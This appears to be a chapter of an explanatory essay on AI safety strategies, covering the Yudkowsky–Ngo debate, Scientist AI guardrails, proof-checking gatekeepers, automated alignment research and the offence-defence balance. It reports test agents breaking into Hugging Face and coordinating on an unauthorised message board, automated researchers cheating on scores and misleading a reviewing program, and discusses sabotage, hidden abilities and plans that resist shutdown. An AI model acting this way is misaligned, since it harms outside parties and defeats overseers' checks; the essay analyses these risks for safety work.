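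An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them to achieve goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) treat agency as a matter of degree, which depends on how intelligent a system is, how strongly it pursues goals and how much it can do. Someone with locked-in syndrome, who is almost completely paralysed, may be very intelligent yet barely able to affect the world. A designer can therefore try to keep the intelligence and remove the goals or the means of acting on them.

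### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky doubts that the needed capability can come without a dangerous agent, because skill at hard problems generalises. A system that learns to drive red cars very well can also drive blue ones, since the steering and the traffic are the same. Its makers might train it to refuse blue cars, but it would still be able to drive them.

He thinks the same is true of planning an act that changes the world. To disable a guarded data centre, a system has to work out how the place operates, predict what the guards will do, and change its plan when something goes wrong. It could use the same abilities to kill the guards or escape from the laboratory that built it.

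Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for making handaxes and outwitting one another, and their descendants built nuclear reactors, even though selection had never rewarded that ability. He also points to an old debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to need separate training for each field. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, turned out to be even more general than Yudkowsky had been arguing.

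Yudkowsky's claim is about what happens by default. He agrees that somebody who understood minds well enough could build an AI that could drive red cars but not blue ones. But he expects the first methods that work to produce general skill, and he thinks the leading developers will have between three months and two years to find better ones.

The analogy is a little unfair, because red and blue cars differ only in their paint. A chess program can beat every human and have no abilities outside chess. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, solved a problem that had defeated biologists for decades, and it has no model of human behavior. So the argument depends on how much the skills needed to prevent unsafe AI overlap with those needed to cause a catastrophe. Yudkowsky accepts this. He said that if designing molecular machines were the same kind of problem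 as predicting protein shapes, a successor to AlphaFold might do it just as safely. He doesn't believe it is, though he counted a narrow system of this kind among the more plausible miracles.

### A planner without goals

Richard Ngo argued the opposite in a written conversation with Yudkowsky in September 2021. He said that people seek power largely because evolution rewarded it, whereas evolution did very little to make them good at science. AI training could do the reverse, so a system that had learned mainly to explain and predict might understand the world far better than people do and still be poor at changing it.

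Ngo compared an AI that had only ever answered questions to a chimpanzee. Chimpanzees are fairly intelligent, but it is hard to teach them science because they didn't evolve to apply their intelligence to it. He expected that such an AI, even if it answered questions at a human level, would have similar trouble running a company or seizing power.

Yudkowsky agreed with Ngo that people could plausibly build a superhuman theorem-prover that wasn't an agent, since a computer can check a proof and the prover needn't know that people exist. He was more worried about scientific AI, because it has to form theories about the real world and plan experiments, and people have to judge its results. Ngo suggested giving it only data from an experiment it hadn't designed or run, such as particle collider records. Yudkowsky agreed that this would remove some of the danger, but he couldn't think of any way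 to save the world with such a system.

Ngo then proposed a system that receives a goal and a description of a situation, and writes a plan that would achieve the goal there. It would reason about how to achieve goals without trying to achieve them itself. Yudkowsky conceded that this would be noticeably less dangerous than an ordinary agent if anyone could build it. But training a system on imaginary situations doesn't guarantee that it will care only about them. A plan that would corrupt its readers in the imaginary case might also corrupt its actual readers. And anyone could turn the planner into an agent by describing the real world to it and connecting it to something that carries out its plans.

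Nate Soares, who was moderating, explained why a plan can be dangerous in itself. Suppose a plan for getting rich works nearly every time, whoever follows it. It must include ways to deal with competitors, hostile officials and bad luck, and it would be alarming even if it had come from a time machine. It would also be hard to stop, because a plan that overcomes most obstacles will tend to overcome its owners' attempts to call it off, unless the planner somehow treats those attempts differently from other obstacles.

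Ngo wondered whether training could at least get the system to spend 99% of its effort on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that if the system could design molecular machines, 1% would be lethal. For instance, if it did the equivalent of 10,000 years of human thinking, it would spend a century manipulating those people.

Ngo and Yudkowsky never settled how intelligent the AI had to be. Ngo granted that how an extremely advanced system does the work may not matter much, but he was thinking about the first systems to surpass people, whose abilities might still be very uneven. Yudkowsky expected the unevenness to start disappearing at about the level of Einstein, and he thought any act large enough to help would require abilities noticeably beyond the human level. So they disagreed partly about how minds work and partly about P,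 the capability needed to stop everyone else from building unsafe AI.

Ngo suggested two less demanding acts. AI might help monitor every AGI project well enough for the United States and China to cooperate without each suspecting the other of racing in secret. Or it might produce evidence of the danger alarming enough to make leaders slow down. Yudkowsky replied that countries would never accept enough monitoring, and that sufficiently compelling arguments would amount to superhuman manipulation. He dismissed the second idea too quickly. An experiment that other laboratories can repeat may persuade people because it is correct, and designing one doesn't require a special talent for manipulation.

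### Good at mathematics, and loose on the internet

Ngo expected AI to become superhuman at mathematics, programming and many kinds of science while it was still far from general. Mathematics has gone roughly as he predicted. In September 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very difficult mathematics problems. In July, models had done much worse at rebuilding real programs and at learning from playing a board game repeatedly.

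This only modestly supports the view that AI systems can have some capabilities without others. The models that excel at mathematics are general-purpose systems that also write software and operate computers, and their makers haven't tried to build one that can only do mathematics. The results show that models gain some skills before others, but the missing skills may still come later. The results are also weak evidence about goals, since a system can be bad at board games and still pursue a goal in ways that nobody authorised.

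In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

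These agents were far from able to stop the world's other developers, so AI can take harmful, unauthorised action long before it reaches P. The break-in was also very far from a global catastrophe, so it doesn't show that the agents had reached D, the capability at which a misaligned system could cause one. But it weakens the hope that a limited task will keep an AI's behaviour within limits. Finding out how a test is scored is a very modest goal, and it still led hundreds of agents to attack a company that had nothing to do with setting the task.

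The incident is less informative about Ngo's planner. OpenAI had built these systems to act and was testing them on hacking, so it isn't surprising that they hacked. If anything, the break-in strengthens the case for trying to build something that isn't an agent. It also shows how slow human supervision can be. The attack ended on 13 July, but OpenAI didn't identify its own agents as the likely attackers until 20 July.

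### Many services with nobody in charge

In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed comprehensive AI services, a large collection of systems that together can do everything a general AI could. Each system has a bounded job, and none has open-ended goals.

Suppose a hospital wants a drug for a rare infection. It might use the services like this:

1. People describe the task and set a budget and a deadline.
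2. A development service assembles the relevant data and trains a model that predicts which molecules will attack the microbe.
3. Other services test the model and look for side effects of the molecules it suggests.
4. People choose a molecule, and the job ends.

The model that searches for molecules doesn't need to represent what a hospital is, or that it is itself a computer program. The development service builds a different system for the next task.

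Drexler's most important step is to treat AI research as another set of services. One system might propose training methods, a second might test them, and engineers would decide which to adopt. AI could then improve very quickly without any single system improving itself, which some people assume rapid progress requires.

The arrangement gets harder to maintain when the task keeps changing. Someone has to decide which service to use next and how to combine the results, and people may be too slow. An AI that made these decisions would need to understand the whole task and pursue it for as long as it lasts, so it would look a lot like the agent the arrangement was supposed to avoid. This may not matter for drug discovery, because a microbe can't learn of a plan and work around it. But a rival developer would react to every move, so people would be most tempted to put an agent in charge of a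 task like stopping one.

Drexler described a way AI might develop, not a product that someone could finish. Companies sell many narrow AI tools, but Bengio and colleagues observed in 2025 that the leading companies were increasingly trying to build generalist agents, which can plan and act across almost every kind of task.

### A scientist that only answers questions

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, and his co-authors propose a system called Scientist AI. It combines a world model, which generates theories that might explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. The answers are probabilities, and the system considers many theories at once instead of committing to the most likely one.

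Today's chatbots first learn to continue human text, which contains many false statements. Scientist AI would keep "someone wrote X" separate from "X is true". It could then explain why a salesman calls his car reliable without adopting his opinion or motives.

The designers take several measures to keep goals from creeping in:

- The system learns from a fixed set of data, so it can't improve its score by changing the world.
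- It starts afresh with each question and keeps no memory of earlier ones.
- People can ask what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer.

The last measure matters when a forecast can affect the outcome, as in an election. Suppose predicting a win for either candidate would encourage that candidate's supporters enough to make the prediction come true. Either forecast would then be accurate, so the forecaster would in effect choose the winner. If the question assumes the forecast stays secret, the forecaster no longer has that choice.

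Bengio and colleagues also argue that a theory with a hidden agenda is unlikely to be favored, because the system assigns shorter theories a higher starting probability. If the agenda adds 10 bits to a theory's length, the theory starts out 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times less probable. This is a good argument against an agenda that adds nothing to the theory's predictions, but it is weaker if some goal-directed process is a compact way of making good predictions. The designers say that the problem needs more research.

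Scientist AI could help researchers by suggesting experiments that would best distinguish between competing theories. It could also act as a guardrail, a system that checks another AI's proposed actions before they take effect. The check has three steps:

1. Scientist AI works out the plausible interpretations of a safety rule.
2. It estimates the probability that the proposed action would violate at least one of them.
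3. If the probability is above a set limit, it blocks the action.

Suppose the rule is "do not endanger patients", and an agent proposes to move a hospital's records overnight. The risk might be 0.1% if only deaths count as endangering patients, but 3% if delayed operations count too. A guardrail with a 1% limit blocks the move, even though the agent could defend it under the narrower interpretation.

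People would have to choose the limit carefully, because small risks accumulate. An agent that takes 10,000 actions, each with an independent 0.01% chance of serious harm, has about a 63% chance of causing serious harm at least once. The guardrail also has to evaluate actions together. If it had evaluated the 70,000 messages and files in the Hugging Face incident one at a time, it might well have allowed most of them.

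When the proposal appeared in 2025, the complete system was still a research plan. For the short term, Bengio and colleagues suggest adapting existing language models as guardrails, though they admit these aren't perfectly reliable. They would train the complete system from scratch, because a model that begins by imitating people might pick up human goals along with human knowledge.

### Checking a plan before anyone uses it

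A stricter kind of guardrail requires a mathematical guarantee. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes designs with three components. A world model describes how the AI's surroundings behave, a safety specification states what must or mustn't happen, and a verifier checks whether the AI meets the specification according to the model. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds speculative research, set up its Safeguarded AI programme to develop such a system, which it calls a gatekeeper.

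The British electricity grid makes a convenient example, because its frequency has to stay close to 50 hertz. A gatekeeper might work as follows:

1. Engineers, with help from AI, model how demand varies and how equipment fails. Where they are unsure, they assume the worst.
2. They specify that the frequency must stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz.
3. A powerful AI proposes a plan for running the grid, along with a proof that the plan meets the specification.
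4. A much simpler program checks the proof.
5. If the proof is valid, the gatekeeper lets the plan go ahead. Otherwise, a basic controller that the engineers already trust runs the grid.

The engineers wouldn't need to understand or trust the AI that wrote the plan. Even if it were far cleverer than they are and had terrible goals, it couldn't use a plan that failed the check. Alice's theorem-proving machine from Arbital is attractive for the same reason, but an important difference is that the plan does something in the real world.

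However, the guarantee covers only what is in the model and the specification. If the engineers forget that the AI could send misleading messages to power-station staff, a plan that includes such messages might pass. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* therefore doesn't require a complete model of the world, but it does call for the model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and to err on the side of caution where feasible.

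A model good enough to support a safety proof may be achievable for a power grid, which mostly obeys well-understood physics. A gatekeeper for a system that disables foreign data centres would need such a model of how a nuclear-armed government responds to sabotage, and nobody has one. If the modellers assumed the worst, every plan would carry a possibility of war and the gatekeeper would reject them all. If they assumed a milder response, the proof would be only as reliable as that assumption.

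Learned world models with guarantees were still at an early stage in 2026. In February, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) presented models that are both predictive and open to formal analysis as a vision for the next generation of agents. It cites some encouraging results, including learned models whose errors researchers can measure. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, warns that accurate predictions don't make a model safe. An error can enter through the observations, the system's memory or the way it carries out its decisions, and later updates may preserve it. For example, a power grid model that is accurate for almost the whole year could still be wrong on the day of a storm.

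Scientist AI depends just as heavily on its world model. Both designs look most promising for tasks where people already understand the environment fairly well and nobody is trying to defeat the system.

### The developer who doesn't install it

A guardrail protects both the people who install it and everyone else from their AI, but it offers no protection against a developer who chooses not to use one.

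In the earlier example of nine careful developers and a reckless tenth, the world had about a 10% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe. If the nine install perfect guardrails, that chance rises only to about 11%, because most of the risk comes from the tenth.

A guardrail would probably prevent a laboratory from using its AI to stop another developer from building unsafe AI. Suppose the AI proposes to disable 200 data centres, and each operation has an independent 2% chance of killing somebody. The chance of at least one death is about 98%, so any guardrail with a sensible limit on the risk of death would block the plan. The operators could have the guardrail weigh those deaths against the catastrophe that the plan might prevent, but then an AI could get a violent plan approved by exaggerating the danger from a rival. A strict guardrail therefore makes an AI poorly suited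 to a pivotal act, which may be a good thing.

The designs could still affect the reckless developer indirectly, by making it easier for governments to stop it. Bengio and colleagues think global coordination is the only solution to the race between companies and countries. They hope it will be easier to achieve if people can get many of AI's benefits without building dangerous agents. A government that could get new medicines from Scientist AI would give up less by banning such agents. Guarantees might also give regulators something definite to demand, just as a building inspector can ask for an engineer's calculations.

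The designs could also make matters worse. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could turn Scientist AI into an agent by asking it how to achieve a goal, acting on the answer, and feeding the results into the next question. Yudkowsky had made nearly the same point about Ngo's planner four years earlier. If the tenth developer stole a copy, he would have an excellent model of the world and no guardrail. Bengio and colleagues therefore want security measures and laws to control how people use the system, even though it is meant to have no goals of its own.

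## Whether many weaker systems could do the work

A company that has trained one AI can run many copies of it. If each copy could do the work of a competent researcher, enough copies working together might do what would otherwise take a system much cleverer than people.

### How many copies?

Karnofsky estimated in 2022 how many copies of the first human-level AI its developer could run. He used "human-level" to mean able to do roughly anything a person working remotely at a computer could do. Training such a system takes far more computing than running one copy, so the computers that trained it could then run a great many copies.

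He assumed that training would take about 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy would take about 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the same computation could run about 317 million copies for a year, a number equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population.

Both inputs are guesses, based on a report that compared AI with the human brain. Karnofsky chose figures for an early arrival, around 2036, and his running cost is about a tenth of the report's central estimate. The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

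| Operations to train the AI | Operations per second to run one copy | Copies that could run for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 317 million |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 32 million |
| 10²⁸ | 10¹⁵ | 317,000 |
| 10²⁸ | 10¹⁷ | 3,200 |

Even the 3,200 copies in the last row would amount to a large research institute. A copy can work all 8,760 hours of the year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000, so together they would work as many hours as 14,000 people.

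A reader asked Karnofsky how a company that had spent its whole budget on training could afford to run anything. He replied that once a speculative project had proved transformative, somebody would probably provide at least as much money again. A harder problem is that adding researchers doesn't speed up research proportionally. Like the uploaded researchers, the copies would often have to wait for experiments, and they would compete with those experiments for computers.

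Karnofsky used the number to argue that AI could defeat all of humanity without being cleverer than people, because hundreds of millions of copies could earn money, recruit human allies and develop weapons. Having more copies therefore increases the danger as well as the help they could provide. D, the danger threshold, also depends on how many copies are running and what they can reach. One human-level AI on a guarded computer might be harmless even though 300 million of them spread through the economy would not be. A laboratory could limit itself to a few thousand copies and watch them closely, but it would give up most of the advantage in numbers.

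### Many contributions, none of them decisive

Christiano replied to Yudkowsky's 2022 list with a list of his own, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that powerful AI could well disempower humanity, that no clear warning need come first, and that getting everyone to refrain from building it would be a kind of diplomacy that has often failed. But he called the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided, because aligned AI could reduce the danger in several less dramatic ways:

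- It could advance alignment research.
- It could show convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, which would make it easier for governments and companies to agree on limits.
- It could use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. For instance, if well-behaved AI systems had already taken the easy profits, a rogue one would find it harder to get rich.

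Christiano expects AI to be able to suggest ideas, find problems with them and propose changes, at least in a small way, well before it can double the speed of AI research. By the time it can double that speed, it should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. In his view, Yudkowsky's stories of an AI that suddenly invents molecular machines and overpowers everyone leave out the slightly weaker systems that would come first. Those systems would already have either killed people in some more ordinary way or made human science far more advanced. He also thinks a system couldn't easily hide its abilities while it waited, because developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, and this would train away any tendency to hold back.

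Christiano also argues that governments would rightly see a laboratory with enough power to restrict everyone's computers as a threat to their existence. He thinks it would be historically unusual for ordinary political work to succeed in restricting dangerous AI, but he gives it a better chance than Yudkowsky gives humanity of surviving.

Christiano says he mostly states these disagreements without arguing for them. If AI improves in sudden jumps, the intermediate systems might exist for only a few weeks. Still, he gives a good reason not to judge weak AI by whether it could carry out one dramatic act. That test assumes the AI would act on today's world, but each new system would work in a world that earlier ones had already changed.

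### How Leike's plan would work

Leike's minimal viable product, an AI aligned well enough to speed up alignment research, is a concrete plan of this sort. In 2022 he thought the main shortage was of people, since his field had more promising projects than researchers to do them. An AI that did research would let a laboratory turn computing power, and therefore money, into progress on alignment. The work might go like this:

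1. Researchers give a model the parts of their job that it can already do, such as writing code.
2. As the model improves, it also proposes research ideas, perhaps a hundred or perhaps a million.
3. People pick out the good ideas, with help from AI that they already trust.
4. They use the results to align a more capable model, which takes over more of the research.

People would never have to align a superintelligence themselves. At each stage they would only have to align the next model.

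The plan depends most on the third step. Leike told 80,000 Hours that for many tasks, including alignment research, evaluating work is easier than producing it. Suppose one idea in a thousand is good, and reviewers accept 90% of the good ideas and 1% of the bad ones. Out of a million ideas, they would accept 900 good ones and 9,990 bad ones, so only about 8% of the accepted ideas would be good. If they accepted 0.01% of the bad ones instead, about 90% would be good. Generating more ideas wouldn't improve either percentage.

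A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* objects that choosing ideas that look promising to a human reviewer also favours ideas that fool the reviewer. Leike replies that if people can't recognise a good proposal even with AI's help, they won't adopt good proposals from other people either. That is true, but it shows only that the problem also applies to human proposals, and doesn't solve it.

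In 2023 OpenAI set up a team to pursue the plan, with a fifth of the company's computing power. According to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team's goal was to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of about human level, which would help to solve alignment for superintelligence within four years. The team no longer exists, but Leike has continued similar work at Anthropic.

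### Two feedback loops

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith describes a broader strategy that includes Leike's and calls it "AI for AI safety". The strategy involves two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, AI helps developers build more capable AI, which helps them even more. In the safety loop, people use AI they can already run safely to get better at handling AI, and can then safely use a more capable system. The strategy succeeds if the safety loop either outpaces the capabilities loop or restrains it.

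The safety loop strengthens three things, which Carlsmith calls security factors:

- **Safety progress** is the ability to develop more capable AI safely. Automated alignment research belongs here, as does AI used for defence.
- **Risk evaluation** is the ability to tell how dangerous a new system would be. AI could design tests, and it could make forecasts that people later score against what happened.
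- **Capability restraint** is the ability to hold back when holding back is necessary. AI could look for deals that suit both sides, or help to invent inspections that reveal cheating without revealing secrets.

Many people and many AI systems would each contribute something. Carlsmith suggests calling the result a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts".

He hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to radically strengthen these factors but has no realistic way to disempower humanity. This means that U is below D and developers are somewhere between the two thresholds. Better security widens the gap by raising D, and AI can help improve security. U may also differ between tasks, since an AI might be able to help negotiators before it could do original alignment research.

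Carlsmith thinks it isn't at all clear that AI will be able to transform safety work before it becomes too dangerous to use without being aligned first. MIRI's leaders took a similar view in early 2024. They thought people should stop trying to solve alignment until they had found ways to become smarter.

Even if the sweet spot exists, it may not last. Suppose developers working at today's pace would take two years to get from U to D. If AI makes them four times as fast, they will take six months, and they might spend three of those months finding out that they had passed U and reorganising their work. A deliberate slowdown would help most at this stage, because AI could do much safety work in the time gained. But Carlsmith concedes that people are right to be suspicious of developers who race ahead and promise to slow down at the last moment. One commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's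 disagreements with Yudkowsky* thinks the main difficulty is stopping at a system that can do research by itself but isn't yet much more competent than people.

The people in charge would also have to get the AI to do its best work on safety and to spend enough time on it. All the leading developers would have to stay below D, not just the most careful one.

### What automated researchers have done

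Anthropic's experiments are the closest thing so far to Leike's plan in practice. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the first, which dealt with a small-scale version of the problem of supervising AI that is smarter than people. A weak model trains a stronger one, and the score is the share of the performance gap between them that the training closes. The score is 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it possibly could.

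Two human researchers spent a week improving known methods and scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, sharing their results on a forum, and scored 0.97. Their combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, concludes that automating this kind of research is already practical.

The success didn't carry over fully to other settings. The best method scored 0.94 on new mathematics tasks but 0.47 on coding, and it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on one of its production models. The agents also cheated. One was supposed to have the weak model teach the strong one to judge whether code was correct, but it ran the code and read off the answers instead.

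A larger experiment followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents ten kinds of misbehaviour to reduce in small open models, including deception, flattery and power seeking. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and tried again. Failing to improve on any one of three to five tests reduced the whole score to zero.

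The leading methods beat the untrained model on all ten problems, even on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers submitted ideas for seven of the problems and had up to eight hours to develop each one. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours. Each agent cost about $4 per hour, compared with $150 per hour for the researchers.

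Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it may partly reflect luck. If 150 equally good methods had scores with a typical random error of 2 points, the best score would be about 5 points better than the method's true performance.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Leike's plan repeats this step, in which one model helps to align a more capable one. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an audit of the ten kinds of misbehaviour, while the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. But the early version had received some alignment training before the test, and Sonnet 5 was working to raise its score on that same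 audit.

Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Mostly, agents resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight cases an agent tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, made the final decision on what counted as cheating, so it may have failed to recognise some tricks.

### The same model on an open question

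All these tasks came with a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research that had none. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas of language models and one about detecting when a model's data have changed. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question, with six days, $3,000 for running the model and separate credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the results as they would for a leading conference.

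The human experts rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including debugging rented computers and running hundreds of experiments. Nearly all the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on the engineering. But they lacked judgement. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, on the basis of small experiments, and finished with more than half their budget for running the model unspent. Each could ask another copy of the model to review its draft. These reviews never recommended acceptance and raised many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

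Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading text written by an AI. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in much the same ways.

Claude Opus 4.8 did very well in one of these studies and badly in the other, so the difference is probably largely due to the task. The model may already have passed U for alignment problems that people can measure, but still be below it for problems where somebody first has to work out what to measure. Yudkowsky's supporters would expect the hardest parts of alignment to be of the second kind.

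The companies' own figures suggest faster progress, but outsiders can't easily check them. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude was writing most of the company's code. Press reports put the share at 80% (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*) or over 90% (The Decoder, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*). OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that this isn't in OpenAI's 81-page safety document.

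Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that only evidence from inside AI companies can show how much AI speeds up AI development. But the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of this speedup. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic says its engineers' reviews of Claude's code have already become the bottleneck.

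### Does AI speed up the danger as well?

If AI speeds up alignment research and dangerous research equally, it may not help. Suppose alignment is six years away at today's pace and a dangerous system is four years away. If AI triples the speed of both, alignment takes two years and the dangerous system takes sixteen months, so alignment still comes too late. For alignment to come first in this example, its speedup has to be more than 1.5 times as large as the speedup in dangerous research.

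There are reasons to expect the opposite. Leike admitted that an AI able to do alignment research would be very similar to one that speeds up AI progress in general, because the daily work is much the same. Developers can also measure capability more easily than alignment, and experiments with automated researchers suggest that AI automates measurable work first. Chen and colleagues worry that the worst alignment failures may appear only after an AI has worked for days, in which case each experiment would take days instead of half an hour.

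Christiano accepts that AI will speed up both alignment and capabilities research. His reply addresses scenarios where AI improves itself beyond human control before it has been of any use to alignment researchers. Leike thought that AI would come to automate AI research anyway, so using it for alignment would have little downside, and refusing to would leave alignment as the only part of the field still working at human speed. This is a good argument for using AI in safety research, but it doesn't show that safety research will outpace capabilities research, which is why Carlsmith wants restraint as well.

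### Results that nobody can check

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that the plan could fail even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. Before releasing a new model, a developer has to estimate how likely the model is to be secretly pursuing its own goals. Researchers can't find out by giving it the chance to cause a catastrophe, so they rely on indirect tests and then judge how much the tests prove. People are often bad at such judgements. For example, physicists believed for decades, without good evidence, that an ether carried light waves.

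In most sciences, later experiments correct mistakes like this one, but in alignment the mistake might first come to light through a catastrophe. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at AISI, also expect AI's mistakes to be harder to find than people's. Rewarding an AI during training for work that reviewers approve of tends to leave the mistakes they miss. AI also makes mistakes that no person would make, such as giving a test a file name that reveals to the model what it is being tested for.

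Using many copies of one AI adds to the problem, because they may all make the same mistakes. Suppose you start with even odds that a new model is safe, then read ten papers, each of which would double those odds on its own. If the papers are independent, the odds become 1,024 to 1. If all ten depend on one doubtful assumption, together they may provide little more evidence than a single paper, which would make the odds about 2 to 1. The chance that the model is unsafe would then be about 33%, not 0.1%. Copies of one AI are especially likely to share an assumption without anyone noticing, because they have the same training and habits of thought.

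A misaligned AI would make all this worse, because it might do honest work on other subjects while secretly undermining its work on safety, a behavior Carlsmith calls differential sabotage.

Christiano replies that checking is much easier than inventing in nearly every field, and that Yudkowsky is far too confident that alignment is an exception. People can also break a large question into smaller ones that are easier to judge, or have two AI systems argue over the weakest point in a proposal. Bowkis and colleagues consider such methods promising but say that none yet has a good way to combine many pieces of evidence that may share a flaw. They suggest trying the methods on finished research projects that the AI hasn't seen, where people already know the right answer. These replies work better for individual experiments and methods than for the overall verdict that a new model is safe, which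 is the judgement that matters most.

### No time between the helper and the danger

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak objects to plans to build an expert AI researcher, have it solve alignment, and only then release powerful AI. AI abilities improve unevenly, and competing companies sell each one as soon as it is useful. He expects that by the time a superhuman safety researcher exists, AI will already be in use throughout society, including in places where it could do enormous harm.

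Barak also doubts that the AI scientist would find a single brilliant solution. He expects safety to need many layers of protection, some of which people have to build in advance. He gives the example of MD5, a widely used method of checking data in computer security. Researchers knew of weaknesses in it in 1996, and attackers could exploit them in practice by 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020. Similarly, a laboratory's AI could discover an excellent safety method overnight, and the rest of the world might take years to adopt it.

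This objection is strong against a plan that saves safety work for a special period between two stages, but weaker against Carlsmith, whose feedback loops can start with today's systems and don't require a pause. Barak himself wants AI to do more and more safety research. He would have developers always devote a fixed and sufficiently high share of their computing to safety, so that safety work grows whenever AI development does. That arrangement doesn't depend on anyone recognising the right moment, though someone still has to choose the share and keep to it when a rival doesn't.

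### What the copies could do about a careless developer

However good alignment research becomes, it won't protect people from the careless developer if he ignores the results, even if a thousand copies work on it instead of one. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay complained that it seemed to describe a single developer's limits, when humanity's survival depends on every developer's. Carlsmith answered that he had simplified deliberately and had discussed the other developers in an earlier essay.

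Research can still make it easier for companies to be careful. In the test with Claude Sonnet 5, the winning method used about 2,400 training examples, while developers of open models have used hundreds of thousands or more for the same stage. A careless company might well adopt a method that needs so little data, but a company that wanted its AI to be ruthless would have no use for it.

The copies could also help stop him. Inspecting the 200 data centres in the earlier example would take 10 million hours a year. About 1,140 copies could do this if they worked continuously and each was as fast as a human inspector. The most pessimistic row of the table has nearly three times as many. But a developer who refused inspection could still carry on.

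## Whether defence can replace prevention

Even if the developer who refused inspection builds an unsafe AI, the world might survive if safe systems are more numerous and have more money and computers behind them. Similarly, banks don't stop people from becoming thieves, but they stay in business because they are hard to rob.

Whether defence can replace prevention for AI depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack compared with defending. For wars over territory, Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to win divided by the cost of the defender's forces. If an attacker needs $3 million to beat $1 million of defences, the ratio is 3 to 1, and even a poorer defender can be safe. If the ratio is 1 to 100, the defender has to spend more than a hundred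 times as much as the attacker to be safe.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that the balance between offence and defence depends on the attacker's aim, the kind of conflict and who is involved. It might be easy to defend against an AI trying to steal money but not against one trying to kill people.

### Copying whatever the attacker does

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) gives a reason to hope that the side with more resources will keep its lead. The assumption is that whatever an unaligned AI can do to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources can do too, with about as much success. "Stealing" means copying. If an unaligned AI makes a fortune by designing batteries, an aligned AI can also design batteries and give its owners the money. The owners don't need to know yet what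 future they want, because they can decide later how to use what they have gained.

Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources, and people with aligned AI control the other 99%. The people can be divided into 99 groups with 1% each. If every group copies the AI's strategy equally well, none of the hundred players can expect to do better than the others, so people should end up with 99% of the influence. Jessica Taylor had made this argument earlier, and Christiano was spelling out its assumptions.

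The copying has to be very good, because small differences in growth compound. If the AI's resources grow by 30% a year and people's grow by 20%, the AI will own more than half of all resources after about 57 years. If those are monthly rates, it will take less than five years.

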